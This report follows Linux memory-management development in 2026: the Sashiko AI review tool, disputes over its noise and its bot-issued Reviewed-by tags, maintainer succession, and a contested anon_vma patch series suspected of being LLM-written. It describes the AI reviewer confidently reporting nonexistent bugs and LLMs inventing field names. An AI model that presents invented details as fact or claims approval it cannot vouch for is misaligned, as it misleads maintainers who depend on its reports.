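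Gushchin answered that there was a trade-off between avoiding false positives and catching bugs. He thought Mason's prompts had initially leaned heavily towards avoiding false positives and so missed real bugs, though he had no hard data. He was considering copying maintainers only on serious problems, and promised not to turn on public email for a subsystem unless its maintainers agreed. For mm, he suggested starting by emailing reviews to the patch author and a list of volunteers.

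He also said that Mason had improved the reviews of BPF code by reading developers' replies to the AI's comments and adjusting the prompts by hand. Someone now had to do the same for every other subsystem, which in mm meant asking for more time from experts who had little to spare.

Corbet (2026), in *Development tools*, reported on 19 March that Andrew Morton expected patch authors to read Sashiko's reviews and respond to them. Exelbierd (2026), in *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, reported that by 1 April Morton wanted to make Sashiko a mandatory part of mm's process, while Stoakes and others objected that it was too noisy and added to the load on overworked maintainers. Morton cited a hit rate of about 60%, but Stoakes pointed out that this was a percentage of reviews, not of individual comments.

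If every review had two comments, each with an independent 37% chance of being right, 60% of reviews would still report at least one real bug. But most of the comments would be wrong, and someone would have to read them all to find the good ones.

Exelbierd, who works on Linux at Microsoft, looked at another possible source of frustration. He downloaded the results for all 406 patch sets that Sashiko had taken from linux-mm and used scripts to sort 466 findings by subject. About 72% concerned the submitted patch, 12% its interaction with existing code, and 9% existing bugs. The scripts could not classify the rest.

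Old bugs appeared in 19% of reviews, where they took up more than a quarter of the text on average. About one author in five was therefore told about someone else's bug and implicitly expected to respond. Exelbierd had also suspected that Sashiko kept reporting the same bugs, but he found almost no repetition. His scripts could not determine whether a finding was correct, so the results did not settle the argument between Morton and Stoakes.

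### The dispute over Reviewed-by tags

By May, Sashiko was sending a Reviewed-by tag for some patches in which it had found no problems. On 16 May, Krzysztof Kozlowski, who works on the kernel's format for describing hardware (devicetree), objected in *Stop false review statements* (2026) that a bot had no right to do this. He pointed out that the documentation defines the tag as a reviewer's statement of opinion, and argued that a tool cannot hold an opinion because it is not a person. He also said that roughly 80–90% of Sashiko's comments were false positives, and promised to object to every tag from such tools.

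Guenter Roeck, who maintains the hardware-monitoring code and had agreed to the tags there, replied that no rule forbade them. He roughly estimated that 80–90% of Sashiko's comments were right. He said it had found real bugs in patches that people had already marked as reviewed, and that he now trusted it significantly more than human reviewers.

Kozlowski got his way on the tag itself. Corbet, who had written the passage Kozlowski quoted, said he had been thinking of human reviewers, although he had not really considered automated ones at the time. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who develops b4, said that the tag is a binding responsibility and that many tools copy the tagged address on later mail about the code. Greg Kroah-Hartman agreed. Gushchin stopped sending the tags that day and accepted Kroah-Hartman's suggestion to report a clean result in ordinary text. He had sent them only so that maintainers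 could tell whether a review had finished without visiting the website.

Jani Nikula, an Intel graphics developer, said that approval from an LLM is less useful than criticism because a maintainer can check a reported bug but cannot tell how rigorous a review was if it only approves the patch. Human reviewers earn trust over time, whereas the quality of Sashiko's reviews depends on the model and on how much computing someone pays for.

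Participants in the thread did not establish how noisy the tool was. Kozlowski and Roeck gave impressions rather than counts, and they work on different code. Gushchin had said in March that some subsystems had much better prompts than others. Danilo Krummrich, who asked for Sashiko on the driver-core list, found its feedback decent for C code but weaker for Rust.

People may also disagree about what counts as noise. Ted Ts'o said the ext4 filesystem developers were happy with the quality of Sashiko's reports, but that some concerned harmless races or old problems unrelated to the patch. A reviewer could consider such a report accurate or dismiss it as noise. Opinions were still divided in July, when Torvalds rebuked opponents of AI in a dispute over Sashiko, as Ferreira reported in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* (2026).

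### More mail for the lists

Sashiko can add a lot of mail. Mauro Carvalho Chehab, another maintainer, got nine replies to a series of 13 patches and would have preferred one short summary. The ext4 developers first had the reviews sent only to the patch author and Ts'o, then decided in May to copy their whole list. People who read a list cannot opt out of reviews that its maintainers have chosen to send there. Kozlowski had asked to stop receiving the reviews but still got them whenever he downloaded a discussion.

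A patch series that goes to several lists makes this harder. Gushchin said that Sashiko combined the email settings of all the lists, though he hoped to give priority to the main list where he could identify it. Until he made that change, one list's settings could cause people on another list to receive email. Changes to mm often involve other parts of the kernel, as Wang's DAMON series did.

Writing only to the author keeps the lists quieter, but Krummrich was concerned that the author might rework the patches to satisfy comments that no reviewer had seen. He wanted Sashiko to tell authors to raise its findings on the list before acting on them.

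Sashiko also generates mail indirectly. A correct finding often leads to a new version of the series, which everyone receives again, and a report about an old bug may lead to a separate patch that needs its own review. But when the author fixes a bug early, no human reviewer has to find and explain it. Nobody in the May thread had figures for whether mail went up or down overall.

### Who is responsible for the prompts

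On 3 April Mason told Stoakes that the subsystem guides were mostly AI-generated and needed very close review. Stoakes had not known this. Mason linked to one of the mm guides, and Stoakes joked that he was tempted to start editing it. Mason answered that he had been hoping Stoakes would edit all six.

The guides are a kind of documentation, and a mistake in one can affect every review that uses it. Hildenbrand's documentation rule, proposed later that month, would have allowed such drafts but required experts to check them.

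Tabba had found one claim in his own guides that was wrong from the start and another that became wrong when the code changed. When a guide lacks detail, the model guesses, and on difficult code it may confidently report a bug based on a hardware detail that does not exist. Tabba cited a complaint by Marc Zyngier, another developer, that such a report is close enough to the truth that a maintainer has to spend time disproving it. He considered such a false report worse than a missed bug.

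Developers discussed the prompts at the annual Linux Storage, Filesystem, Memory Management and BPF Summit in May 2026. According to Tabba, there was support for moving the prompts into the kernel source, but attendees did not decide what standard they should meet or who would be responsible for them.

He proposed naming an owner for each guide in the MAINTAINERS file, separate from the maintainer of the code. The owner would cite a source for every claim and test every rule on a real patch with a known correct verdict. This would give people someone to report mistakes to, but it would also create another job for an expert.

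### What reviewers still have to do

Sashiko does part of the search for defects, but people still have to check what it finds. Under Morton's approach the author checks first, which can save reviewers time when the author knows the code well. Stoakes, for example, could tell which half of the comments on his series were useful. Automated review is likely to help least with AI slop, because people who send patches they do not understand cannot tell which comments are useful. They may change correct code to satisfy a mistaken comment, or simply pass the review back to an LLM.

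A reviewer also decides whether the kernel should have a feature, whether its design is right and whether the sender can maintain it. Wang's series needed a new architecture and the consent of the THP maintainers. The OpenClaw account's early patches were trivial, and the problem was who had sent them. Sashiko tries to check architecture, but the 53% figure is weak evidence of how well it does this, because every bug in the sample came from a change that maintainers had accepted. Ts'o found Sashiko good at pointing out problems but less good at suggesting solutions. Nikula expected his part of the graphics code to keep requiring at least two people for every change, regardless of any LLM review.

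Laurent Pinchart, another developer in the May thread, thought the kernel needed more skilled reviewers. He did not mind beginners sending Reviewed-by tags when they had missed problems, because their reviews improve with practice. An LLM does not learn from a maintainer's reply in the same way, although its developers can improve the tool. In March, Corbet had worried that kernel developers might lose the ability to do their own reviews before Google stopped donating computing time, which he expected it to do eventually.

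## Finding enough reviewers as Andrew Morton steps back, March to August 2026

The mm developers were also looking for more human reviewers in 2026, while Andrew Morton, their most senior maintainer, was preparing to leave. Morton had been collecting mm patches since before the kernel's developers considered memory management a separate subsystem. In April he announced that he would begin to step back.

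### The multi-generational LRU entry

A month earlier, on 26 March, Stoakes had written that mm was moving to "a far more proactive model of maintainership". He wrote this in *MAINTAINERS: update MGLRU entry to reflect current status* (Stoakes, 2026), the patch that proposed turning the inactive maintainers of a newer reclaim method, the multi-generational LRU (least recently used), or MGLRU, into reviewers. The kernel tries to take back the pages that programs have left untouched longest, and MGLRU finds them by sorting pages into groups by age. According to LWN.net's *Weekly Edition for March 12, 2026*, mm developers were exploring whether to improve MGLRU or remove it.

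The MGLRU entry had three maintainers, Morton and the Google developers Axel Rasmussen and Yuanchu Xie, and one reviewer, Wei Xu. Stoakes made Rasmussen and Xie reviewers and added Kairui Song, Qi Zheng, Shakeel Butt and Barry Song. He said he was choosing people trusted elsewhere in the kernel who had already done relevant work or reviews. All four accepted within days, and Xie agreed to the demotion. Butt, who was planning drastic changes to the code, said that anyone doing so should take some responsibility for it.

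Suren Baghdasaryan asked whether a fifth person, Kalesh Singh, was also ready to be a reviewer. Singh promised to try to find time for MGLRU reviews and suggested revisiting the file later. Stoakes also preferred to wait until Singh was involved, and said that getting an R: line should be quick after that. Under this model, people earned a place on the list by reviewing, and maintainers who stopped contributing could lose theirs.

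In June, *MAINTAINERS: move inactive maintainer to CREDITS* (2026) proposed a similar change for memory allocation profiling, a feature that records which parts of the kernel allocate memory. The change would remove Kent Overstreet as a maintainer and credit his past work in the CREDITS file, leaving Baghdasaryan as the only maintainer.

These changes showed contributors more accurately who might answer them, but demoting someone does not free up any reviewing time. The MGLRU entry no longer had a maintainer of its own because, as Stoakes wrote, nobody was quite doing that job. Its files also belonged to other sections, whose maintainers still covered them. The only M: line left in the entry was Morton's, and less than four weeks later he said he was stepping back.

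### Morton's notice and the Zagreb summit

Morton said on 21 April that he intended to begin stepping away from maintaining mm. In the first week of May, the mm developers discussed what to do at their annual summit in Zagreb. *Leading items* reported that Morton opened the session by saying he had received almost no responses. He suggested this was because he was asking others to take on more work.

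One option was to split mm into parts, each with its own source tree. Morton doubted this would be easy. The mm directory had 164 C files, and terms such as "THP" and "NUMA" (machines where some memory is closer to one processor than another) appeared in many of them. Moving code between files would help only a little. The developers would still need one tree to combine the parts and hold everything that belonged nowhere else. Hildenbrand agreed to take over that integration tree.

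Some parts of mm already had their own trees, such as the one Vlastimil Babka ran for the slab allocator. More such trees would spread the work of collecting and testing patches, but someone would still have to read every patch.

Maintainers of separate trees also have to coordinate. In July, changes in Morton's tree conflicted with changes in the tree for live update, a way of replacing the kernel on a running system. Morton moved the conflicting mm series into his stable branch so that Mike Rapoport could base the other work on it.

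Morton was also concerned that a few mm developers did most of the reviewing while many did little, and he said he did not understand why. He described several stages after review that catch bad code: weeks of testing in his tree, more weeks in the main kernel, and later fixes by the stable team and Linux distributors. These stages let mm developers change the code at an "aggressive rate", but he acknowledged that the pace put a lot of pressure on reviewers.

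He feared that mm might become like other projects where busy maintainers ignore email, which he called shameful and unacceptable. Matthew Wilcox said that on some days he could not reply to everything. Dan Williams said the developers had long relied on Morton to press people for answers, and that Hildenbrand and others would now have to do this. Pressing people for answers is a separate job from running the tree, and probably depends more on the standing of the person asking.

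Wilcox said he always advised newcomers to start by reviewing patches, but they often did not. Hildenbrand worried that Sashiko would discourage them further. He thought its reviews should stay off the public lists, because people still learning to review would lose motivation when they saw a machine had already found many of the problems. He wanted automated review to be one of the last lines of defence.

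Hildenbrand's approach would take more of reviewers' time in the short run, because people would have to find bugs that a tool could have reported first. It might help later if more beginners became experts. Sashiko had been public for only about seven weeks, too short a time to know whether it was driving anyone away. Morton said beginners could still contribute because they often notice hard-to-understand code that experienced developers skip over.

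Liam Howlett raised a different problem with automated reviews. A detailed LLM review can seem to a one-time contributor to validate a bad idea. The contributor may then fix the reported bugs and send another version of a patch that the mm maintainers never wanted.

The session did not settle how mm would work after Morton. Hildenbrand said that a working group would consider the development model and that more parts of mm might get their own trees. He also said he would not do all the work himself.

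### Morton had not "just quit"

On 21 May, Artuc (2026) published a more dramatic version of these events on Medium, titled *Linux Memory Had One Maintainer for 26 Years. He Just Quit*. Artuc wrote that Morton had posted one message "and then was silent", and that the team in Zagreb had tried and failed to work out how to replace him. In the Hacker News post *Did the Linux memory management maintainer "just quit"?*, hliyan compared the article with Morton's announcement and LWN's coverage, and asked whether it was right to dismiss the article as alarmist.

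Morton kept working after announcing that he would begin to step away. The Linux kernel's change log, *kernel/linux.git/MAINTAINERS, branch master* (2026), shows that Torvalds merged 20 urgent fixes from him on 1 May, ten days after the announcement. Morton then spoke in Zagreb, where Hildenbrand accepted the integration tree. mm already had more than one maintainer by then, since Hildenbrand had co-maintained the core code since April 2025, when Stoakes created its section. Artuc was right that almost nobody had answered Morton's message; Morton said so himself.

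Morton kept sending mm changes to Torvalds through the summer. He submitted 12 fixes on 20 July (Morton, *hotfixes for 7.2-rc5*, 2026) and a large batch of new mm work during the August merge window (*Merge tag 'mm-stable-2026-08-18-18-39'*, 2026). Torvalds was still merging mm fixes from Morton's tree in late September. Either Hildenbrand was taking over gradually, or the formal handover had not happened yet. It is unclear who was running the tree by December or what the working group had decided.

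### The people who joined

Between March and September 2026, mm developers proposed new roles for at least twelve people:

| Month | Section | Person | New role |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Slab allocator | Harry Yoo | Maintainer, previously reviewer |
| March | Slab allocator | Hao Li | Reviewer |
| March | MGLRU | Kairui Song, Qi Zheng, Shakeel Butt, Barry Song | Reviewers |
| June | Reverse mapping | Lance Yang | Reviewer |
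| July | Transparent huge pages | Usama Arif | Reviewer |
| August | Transparent huge pages | Kiryl Shutsemau | Reviewer |
| September | MGLRU | Baoquan He, Baolin Wang | Reviewers |
| September | NUMA placement | Gregory Price | Co-maintainer |

Arif was on the THP list by late August, and Torvalds merged the September additions. The fate of Shutsemau's patch is less certain. Syzbot recorded it on 27 August while it was still under review.

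Several of the twelve were already reviewing memory-management code. Barry Song, Yang and Wang were THP reviewers, so their new roles spread existing experts over more code. Others were already reviewing the code they were named for. When Babka added Li, he wrote that Li had been doing very useful reviews for a while and that he wanted to "make it official and ensure the Cc's". Stoakes gave a similar reason in *MAINTAINERS: Add Lance as an rmap reviewer* (Stoakes, 2026), praising the reviews Yang had already done. Yang in turn nominated Arif in *MAINTAINERS: add Usama as a THP reviewer* (Yang, 2026), hoping for help with "the ongoing THP review load", and said that Arif already tried to review every THP patch.

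In such cases, the extra reviewing began before the file changed. A listed role may still encourage people to stay involved. Li said that Yoo and Babka had helped Li become more involved by copying Li on slab discussions before Li had a listed role. But after Stoakes's March patch, a contributor who followed the MGLRU entry would copy eight people instead of four.

New reviewers also write patches. Butt planned major changes to MGLRU, and in February Arif had proposed extending THP to 1-gigabyte pages, 512 times the usual size, which was a lot for others to review. Developers who write a lot of code in an area are often the best people to review it, so adding reviewers may not reduce the number of patches per reviewer by much.

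Training a new expert takes years, and the experts who would do the training are the same people reviewing the patches. Yoo was a computer science undergraduate with little kernel experience when he sent his first slab patches in 2021. He said Babka's generous feedback had motivated him to continue, and he became a maintainer five years later. Li also thanked Babka for patient feedback.

### Less time from an experienced reviewer

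On 9 April, Stoakes told a developer who had sent ten THP patches that his time for work on the public kernel was "dramatically reduced". He said he would try to look at the series when he could, but that it would have to wait for the next development cycle.

Another THP series, 14 patches that would let khugepaged assemble huge pages in more sizes, was in its 18th version. Stoakes reminded its author that May had been difficult because of conferences, holidays "and in my case burnout recovery". The latest version had again needed quite a lot of review, so the series would miss Linux 7.2, with 7.3 as the new target. He asked the author not to send new versions without discussing them first, and to accept the pace that people's workload and availability allowed.

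By early July, the THP section listed eleven people, but a few absences could still hold up a series for a whole release. Large changes need reviewers who know the code and have followed earlier versions, so a newly listed reviewer cannot immediately replace one of them. Stoakes blamed both delays on conferences, holidays, burnout and the amount of review the series needed. He did not blame AI-generated patches for either one.

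### The August change to the huge-pages entry

Stoakes had been a THP maintainer since June 2025, when Morton sent Torvalds the change that added him (Morton, 2025, *Merge tag 'mm-hotfixes-stable-2025-06-27-16-56'*). The patch that syzbot tested on 26 August 2026 only deleted his M: line.

It is unclear who wrote the patch, why, or whether Morton merged it. The author listed in syzbot's log is "syz-cluster", the name the testing system uses when it applies someone else's patch to its own copy of the kernel. The log does not include the sender's explanation. Stoakes's Mastodon profile did not mention THP in September, which suggests that he had given up the role by then. He still looked at some THP code, though, and approved a fix to it that Morton committed on 26 September.

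Without the sender's reasons, the patch is not evidence that AI submissions drove Stoakes out of THP. Other possible explanations are his lack of time in the spring and the stricter expectations for maintainers.

If Morton merged both this patch and Shutsemau's, the section had twelve people, one more than in early July. But the number of maintainers fell from three to two. The two were Morton, who was stepping back, and Hildenbrand, who was due to take over Morton's tree.

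## A disputed 15-patch change to memory tracking, May and June 2026

On 27 May 2026 a developer with no previous patches in mm sent the list 15 patches to one of the hardest parts of its code. *[PATCH 0/15] mm: introduce ANON_VMA_LAZY for deferred anon_vma creation* (2026) would have changed reverse mapping for anonymous memory, which has no file behind it. Stoakes, who helps maintain that code, soon concluded that an LLM had probably written the patches. The submitter denied it. One reviewer needed a whole day just to read the series, whereas an expert could see at a glance the errors in the documentation patch that mm developers rejected in April.

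### How the kernel tracks anonymous memory

A process's page tables map its virtual addresses to physical memory, and reverse mapping finds the processes that use a given page. Reverse mapping is fairly simple for a page that came from a file, because the kernel already tracks each file's pages. Anonymous memory, such as the data a program creates as it runs, needs extra records. Oracle's *The Reverse Mapping*, an explainer that Stoakes evidently wrote, describes how those records work.

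The kernel divides each process's addresses into ranges called virtual memory areas (VMAs). When a process first uses anonymous memory in a VMA, the kernel creates a record called an anon_vma. Each physical page stores a pointer to that record and a number giving its position. Another record, the anon_vma_chain, links the anon_vma to the VMA. To find a page's users, the kernel follows the pointer to the anon_vma, searches for anon_vma_chain records that cover the page's position, and gets the VMAs from those records.

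The kernel keeps both records, instead of pointing each page directly at its VMA, because VMAs change. The anon_vma gives the page something stable to point to. If a program unmaps memory in the middle of a VMA, the kernel splits the VMA in two. The kernel also merges neighbouring VMAs, and a program can move a VMA to a different address.

Forking, in which a process creates a copy of itself, makes this much more complicated. The kernel copies the parent's VMAs and page tables but not its data. Parent and child share the same physical pages, and the kernel copies a page only when one of them writes to it. This is called copy-on-write (CoW). The child's VMA needs a link to the parent's anon_vma, for pages they still share, and an anon_vma of its own, for pages it has copied. If the child forks too, the grandchild's VMA normally has three links where the original had one.

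All these records take up memory, and the anon_vmas in a family of processes share one lock. Splitting, merging and moving VMAs are common operations, and each one blocks every other user of the lock while it runs. In a large family, processes can spend a lot of time waiting for the lock.

The kernel once kept fewer records, but it then had to search more processes to find which one used a page. *mm: change anon_vma linking to fix multi-process server scalability issue*, the change that gave each child process its own anon_vmas, describes a workload with 1,000 child processes that each had 1,000 private pages. All million pages belonged to one anon_vma, so the kernel had to check 1,000 processes to find the single user of each page. The replacement code was hard to get right. In April 2010 an anon_vma bug delayed a release candidate by almost a week, and *The case of the overly anonymous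 anon_vma* (Corbet, 2010) reported that several developers had worked on it nearly full-time for days.

### Stoakes's redesign

Stoakes wanted to remove the anon_vma. He had begun by cleaning up the existing code in *[PATCH v2 0/8] mm: clean up anon_vma implementation*, which also reduced the time spent waiting for the lock. According to Oracle's explainer, early tests showed 14% higher throughput in some workloads. The clean-up also introduced a bug, which Stoakes fixed in March 2026 in *[PATCH mm-hotfixes] mm/rmap* after Sasha Levin and another developer reported it.

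Stoakes presented a replacement called a COW context at the Zagreb summit in May. LWN.net's *Keeping COWs in context (a.k.a. anonymous reverse mapping)* quoted him calling the current system "a very broken abstraction" and said he presented his own idea in raw form. The kernel would look up VMAs in each process's existing index, and the design would take advantage of most anonymous pages belonging to a single process. Stoakes had published early code, but it was incomplete and did not work yet. He was still researching how to keep other code from interfering while the kernel moves a page.

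### The proposal and its first reviews

The submitter wanted to save memory while keeping the anon_vma. Many VMAs belong to processes that never fork, so the series delayed creating an anon_vma until a fork required one. Until then, each page would point to a VMA. *[PATCH 10/15] mm: defer anon_vma creation with ANON_VMA_LAZY* (2026) contains the central change. When a process forked, the kernel would first create a normal anon_vma for the parent, and the child would initially have none of its own.

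The cover letter gave these measurements:

| Record | After boot | After opening 24 apps |
|---|---|---|
| anon_vma | 20.4 MB reduced to 0.6 MB | 33.3 MB reduced to 2.6 MB |
| anon_vma_chain | 18.9 MB reduced to 8.1 MB | 31.5 MB reduced to 15.6 MB |

The total saving, net of a slight increase in the memory used for VMAs, was about 29 MB after boot and 46 MB with the apps. Nobody in the thread disputed the figures. Stoakes answered that they mattered only if the kernel could still find every page's users.

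Pedro Falcato, another mm developer, replied within half an hour that the kernel usually creates an anon_vma when the process first uses the memory, not when the kernel sets up the VMA, as stated at the start of the cover letter. Falcato also said that nobody really wanted to maintain a more complicated version of the current system, and that such a large series needed prior discussion and at least an RFC label.

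Stoakes made similar points a few minutes later. The series changed 28 files, adding 1,279 lines and removing 206. It had arrived during the fifth release candidate, when developers are mainly fixing bugs. He thought sending it without contacting him was discourteous, since he had been working on a replacement in public.

About three hours later, after reading the code more thoroughly, he rejected the series and any approach like it. He objected to keeping VMAs alive so that pages could point to them, suspected that the series broke page migration (moving data from one physical page to another), and found no tests. He also strongly suspected the use of AI and advised the submitter to stop sending patches for reverse mapping.

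### Whether an LLM wrote the series

Stoakes pointed to the wording, the poor patch descriptions and the submitter's lack of experience with this code. He had also asked Claude, which estimated an 85–90% probability of heavy AI use. The submitter replied the next day that the email was very unfriendly. They said their English was poor and they used AI to translate patch descriptions, code comments and emails, but they had written the code themselves. They added that their AI tools could not write kernel code effectively.

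Stoakes had no objection to AI translation. He replied that he could find only two kernel patches from the submitter in 2026, one for Bluetooth and one for the scheduler, and some device-tree work from 2018. None of this was in memory management, and he found it hard to believe that the submitter had suddenly reworked one of its most complicated parts.

On 29 May the submitter commented on the early code for Stoakes's redesign. Stoakes wrote that the comments were full of misunderstandings and that they mentioned a field that did not exist in the code. Claude now gave a 75–80% chance that an LLM alone had produced the analysis. Stoakes withdrew his earlier offer to discuss the design.

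The invented field is the strongest of this evidence, because LLMs often make up plausible names. But Stoakes did not say in the thread which field he meant, and the mistake was in an email, not the patches. He also said the submitter had produced the analysis in a few hours, although the submitter had mentioned finding the code about 27 hours earlier.

Claude's percentages add little, since Stoakes did not say what he had asked it or how often it is right about such questions. The wording is also weak evidence, because AI translation would make human work sound AI-generated. The submitter could be experienced despite the missing history, because an engineer can work on a company's own kernel for years without sending anything to the public lists. Barry Song, a memory-management reviewer, had heard from one of the submitter's colleagues that the submitter was the main expert in that area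 at their company, a phone maker.

The evidence gives reasons for suspicion but does not settle who wrote the code. Stoakes said on 2 June that nobody could ever be certain, but that he would not have raised the matter unless he was pretty sure. He had sounded more certain on social media, where he posted as ljs and called the series blatant AI slop. He also said there that he had at first feared someone had beaten him to the redesign and made weeks of his work pointless.

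### The argument over Stoakes's tone

Song believed the submitter meant well and asked Stoakes to give them a chance to build trust. Song suggested language, culture and unfamiliarity with the memory-management community might explain the clumsy approach. Stoakes asked what Song would have him do with a huge series from someone with that record. He was friendlier to the submitter's colleague, who had written that the company simply wanted to reduce memory costs. Stoakes invited the colleague's team to test and criticise his redesign.

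On 1 June the submitter accused Stoakes of inconsistency for inviting discussion and then refusing it after one small comment. The accusation had some basis, because Stoakes had said on 28 May that he would welcome criticism once his design was ready for comments. The submitter also gave an example in which a process creates 1,000 VMAs and then 1,000 children, and each child keeps just one of the VMAs. The current system has to check two VMAs for each page. The submitter expected the COW context to check 1,000 processes, much as the kernel did before it gave each child its own anon_vmas. The submitter may have misread unfinished code, but nobody in the main thread answered the example.

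Song, who had published a blog post in Chinese about the series, encouraged the submitter to continue, as did another reviewer, Lance Yang. Stoakes told them this was not helpful. He wrote that maintaining code was thankless and that, given the case he had made, their replies were "really quite disappointing". Falcato agreed with him. Harry Yoo thought encouraging a second version without answers to the basic questions would waste everyone's time.

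Stoakes explained his position at length late that evening, after several hours of discussion off the list. He returned to his January argument about limited reviewing time. He feared that maintainers would be overwhelmed unless they could quickly dismiss work with significant signs of wholesale AI generation. He argued that if he treated the series as an ordinary technical mistake, each answer would lead to another reply, possibly written by an LLM.

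Stoakes complained on social media, as ljs, that people thought badly of him for resisting AI slop. Someone suggested that nobody would have objected if he had left AI out of it, and he answered that this would have caused the back-and-forth he was trying to avoid. But accusing the submitter did not prevent it either. He wrote on 28 May that he would spend no more time on the series, then sent at least eleven more messages to the thread. He also had enough reason to reject the series without guessing who or what wrote it, because the mm developers wanted to replace the anon_vma, not extend it. As a maintainer of the code, he could also have relied on the January guidelines, but he did not cite them.

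### Whether the code was sound

Yoo asked the most basic technical question on 2 June. VMAs can split and merge at any time, so Yoo wanted to know how a page could safely point to one. The submitter replied with a formula:

base = VMA's start address − (VMA's recorded position × page size)

page's address = base + (page's position × page size)

Suppose a VMA starts at page 1,000 of a process's address space and its recorded position is also 1,000, so its base is 0. If the kernel splits the VMA at page 1,010, the second half gets a start and a recorded position of 1,010, so its base is still 0. The kernel can therefore keep using the original VMA to work out a page's address, and then look up whichever VMA now covers that address. If the process moves the memory to page 5,000, the recorded position stays at 1,000 and the base becomes 4,000. The series would then create a normal anon_vma and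 update the pages to point to it.

Stoakes went through this point by point, "against my better judgment". He accepted the arithmetic for splits and merges as a roundabout statement of an existing rule. He mainly objected that the original VMA might have to stay in memory after the process had unmapped it, so that pages could still refer to it. This would give VMAs a second purpose and complicate the rules for when the kernel can free them.

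He also thought the locking was unsafe because a fork could change what a page pointed to while other code was looking for the page's users. The submitter planned to check afterwards and repeat the search if anything had changed. In the same message, the submitter admitted accidentally leaving this retry out of the posted code, though the description of patch 13 mentioned it. Careless AI generation or an ordinary slip in preparing the patches could have caused the mismatch. Stoakes replied that a retry would not be enough, because some operations, including migration, need the records to stay unchanged until they finish.

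Hildenbrand was more concerned about who would maintain the result. He wrote that he needed Stoakes's diagrams to follow the existing system, and that Stoakes might be one of three people in the world who understood it in full detail. The series made that system more complex. Xu Xin, the reviewer who spent a day reading the series, liked the idea but said the important changes began only at patch 10. The submitter replied that the original work had been essentially three patches, and that they had added more layers to make it easier to understand.

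The posted series was not ready to merge, because it had no tests and, by the submitter's own account, lacked a necessary part. It is less clear whether someone could have made the idea work. Stoakes suspected that it broke migration, but nobody in the thread demonstrated a failure. Song had heard that the company had run the code for months without serious trouble, but the submitter described only preliminary tests on a phone. The mm developers had little reason to investigate further, because they did not want the design even if it worked.

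### A large change from a newcomer

Falcato, Hildenbrand, Xu and Song agreed that the submitter should have started a discussion before sending a finished series, and the submitter apologised for not knowing the process. Yoo advised newcomers to review other people's patches first and then take on small tasks.

Suren Baghdasaryan made the same criticism more gently on 9 June. Baghdasaryan ruled out adding the series to Android's common kernel and urged everyone to help Stoakes's redesign succeed, but was also pleased that Android companies were working with the public project after years of developing in isolation. Hildenbrand agreed and offered to advise anyone unsure how to contribute.

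The main thread contains 47 messages, including the cover letter, from ten people. Stoakes wrote 16, the submitter 13, Song seven, Hildenbrand three, Yoo and Falcato two each, and the other four people one each. Six people besides the submitter discussed the design or the code in some detail. The two messages of 9 June and at least one reply to an individual patch bring the total to at least 50. One message from late May went to more than 50 people and five mailing lists.

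The number of hours spent is harder to establish. Stoakes said he had spent "many hours", and Xu spent a day. The thread also affected other work. On 4 June Stoakes promised to concentrate for a month on getting part of his redesign ready, and Hildenbrand offered to take over as much of Stoakes's reviewing as necessary.

Much of this burden did not depend on whether an LLM had written the code. Fifteen handwritten patches with the same design, no tests and no prior discussion would have raised the same technical questions. Stoakes's larger worry was that AI could make such series much more common by reducing the work needed to write them. One series cannot show whether that was happening, and the submitter did not say how long it had taken.

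The submitter posted a complete rewrite on 7 July, this time labelled as an RFC. *[RFC PATCH v2 00/13] mm: rework anon_vma and remove anon_vma_chain* (2026) had 13 patches and added 1,056 lines. It replaced the links between records with a simpler list and reported savings of about 35 MB on an Android device after boot. Hildenbrand replied within two hours that it again added complexity to something complicated. The submitter argued that the new structure was simpler than the old one.

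In his final answer, Hildenbrand called the first version "absolute horrible" and asked why anyone should study another set of data structures and locks for something the developers wanted to remove. He said that something did not add up, but did not accuse the submitter of using an LLM. The submitter replied that the aim was to save memory and share the work, and wished him all the best.

By then, Stoakes was sending changes to prepare for the redesign. His series on private copies of file pages began as ten patches in *[RFC PATCH 00/10] mm/rmap* and had grown to 15 by 20 July, when he sent *[PATCH v2 00/15] mm/rmap*. He had not yet sent the redesign itself.

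## Warnings and changing rules, July to October 2026

On 1 July 2026 Christian Brauner, who maintains the kernel's common filesystem code, proposed simplifying the Assisted-by tag that developers were supposed to put on AI-assisted patches. The tag named the tool and the model version, which Brauner thought gave AI companies free advertising in the kernel's history. He would have preferred to drop disclosure altogether, because most people outside the core group ignored it, but he offered "Assisted-by: LLM" as a minimum. The discussion ran for most of July, and in it Stoakes described what was happening in memory management.

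### What Stoakes asked for

On 2 July Stoakes wrote of a "huge surge of AI generated code in mm". He returned to his January argument about limited reviewing time and now considered the imbalance a threat to the project's existence.

He wanted to keep the label, without the model's name, and add a note on how much of the work the LLM had done. Hildenbrand had suggested short comments after the tag, ranging from "translate commit message" to an admission that the LLM did everything and the sender understood none of it. Stoakes said he had recently objected to a labelled patch series that seemed entirely LLM-generated, and that such a note would have helped.

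Stoakes most wanted to be able to dismiss slop quickly. He wrote that others had second-guessed him when he tried this before, so developers needed "total clarity that it's OK to do this". He was probably referring to the argument over the anon_vma series a month earlier.

The January guidelines already let maintainers reject work that its sender could not defend, and Stoakes quoted the passage. But the separate guide for AI coding assistants did not link to those guidelines. Someone who read only that guide would learn how to label a patch, but not that a maintainer could refuse it without a detailed review. Stoakes sent a patch the same day to link the two documents.

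Vlastimil Babka agreed with him about dismissing slop but not about the tag. A sender can leave it out and deny using an LLM, and nobody can prove otherwise, so the rule penalises honest people. Babka wanted to drop the tag and let maintainers give low priority to whatever they judged to be slop, without fear of seeming irresponsible. Jori Koolstra, who reviews some first-time contributors' patches, also thought maintainers should not have to defend such decisions.

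Laurent Pinchart replied to Babka that hiding LLM use also has a downside, because maintainers trust the sender less afterwards. Stoakes expected that newcomers would eventually start with no trust and have to earn it. He disliked this but saw no way to avoid it.

Brian Foster proposed a bot that would look for signs of slop and reply publicly before anyone reviewed the patch. Stoakes said he had tried LLM detection on some series and found it reliable, though he gave no error rate. He worried that senders would use AI to defeat it. Foster replied that the bot could look for specific faults, such as comments that merely repeat the code. A sender who got past the bot by fixing those faults would have improved the patch. Stoakes said he wouldn't mind trying this, but expected that others would be hard to persuade. The bot might also have added mail to the lists, as Sashiko had, although a reviewer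 could read one warning much faster than a series.

Tom's Hardware quotes another remark Stoakes made in July, about a "recent wave of slop" in mm. He said the time wasted on it was "already too much" and that this was only the start. The article does not describe the occasion, but he made much the same complaint in his messages of 2 July.

### The cost of 1,000 submissions

Stoakes also said that what kills a project is "1,000 slop submissions that 2 or 3 people have to do something with". Tom's Hardware, writing on 10 November, put the remark about a month earlier, but Goodtech's report dates it to July. The July date would make it part of the summer's argument over labels, while the later date would mean Stoakes was still making the same complaint after the rules had changed further.

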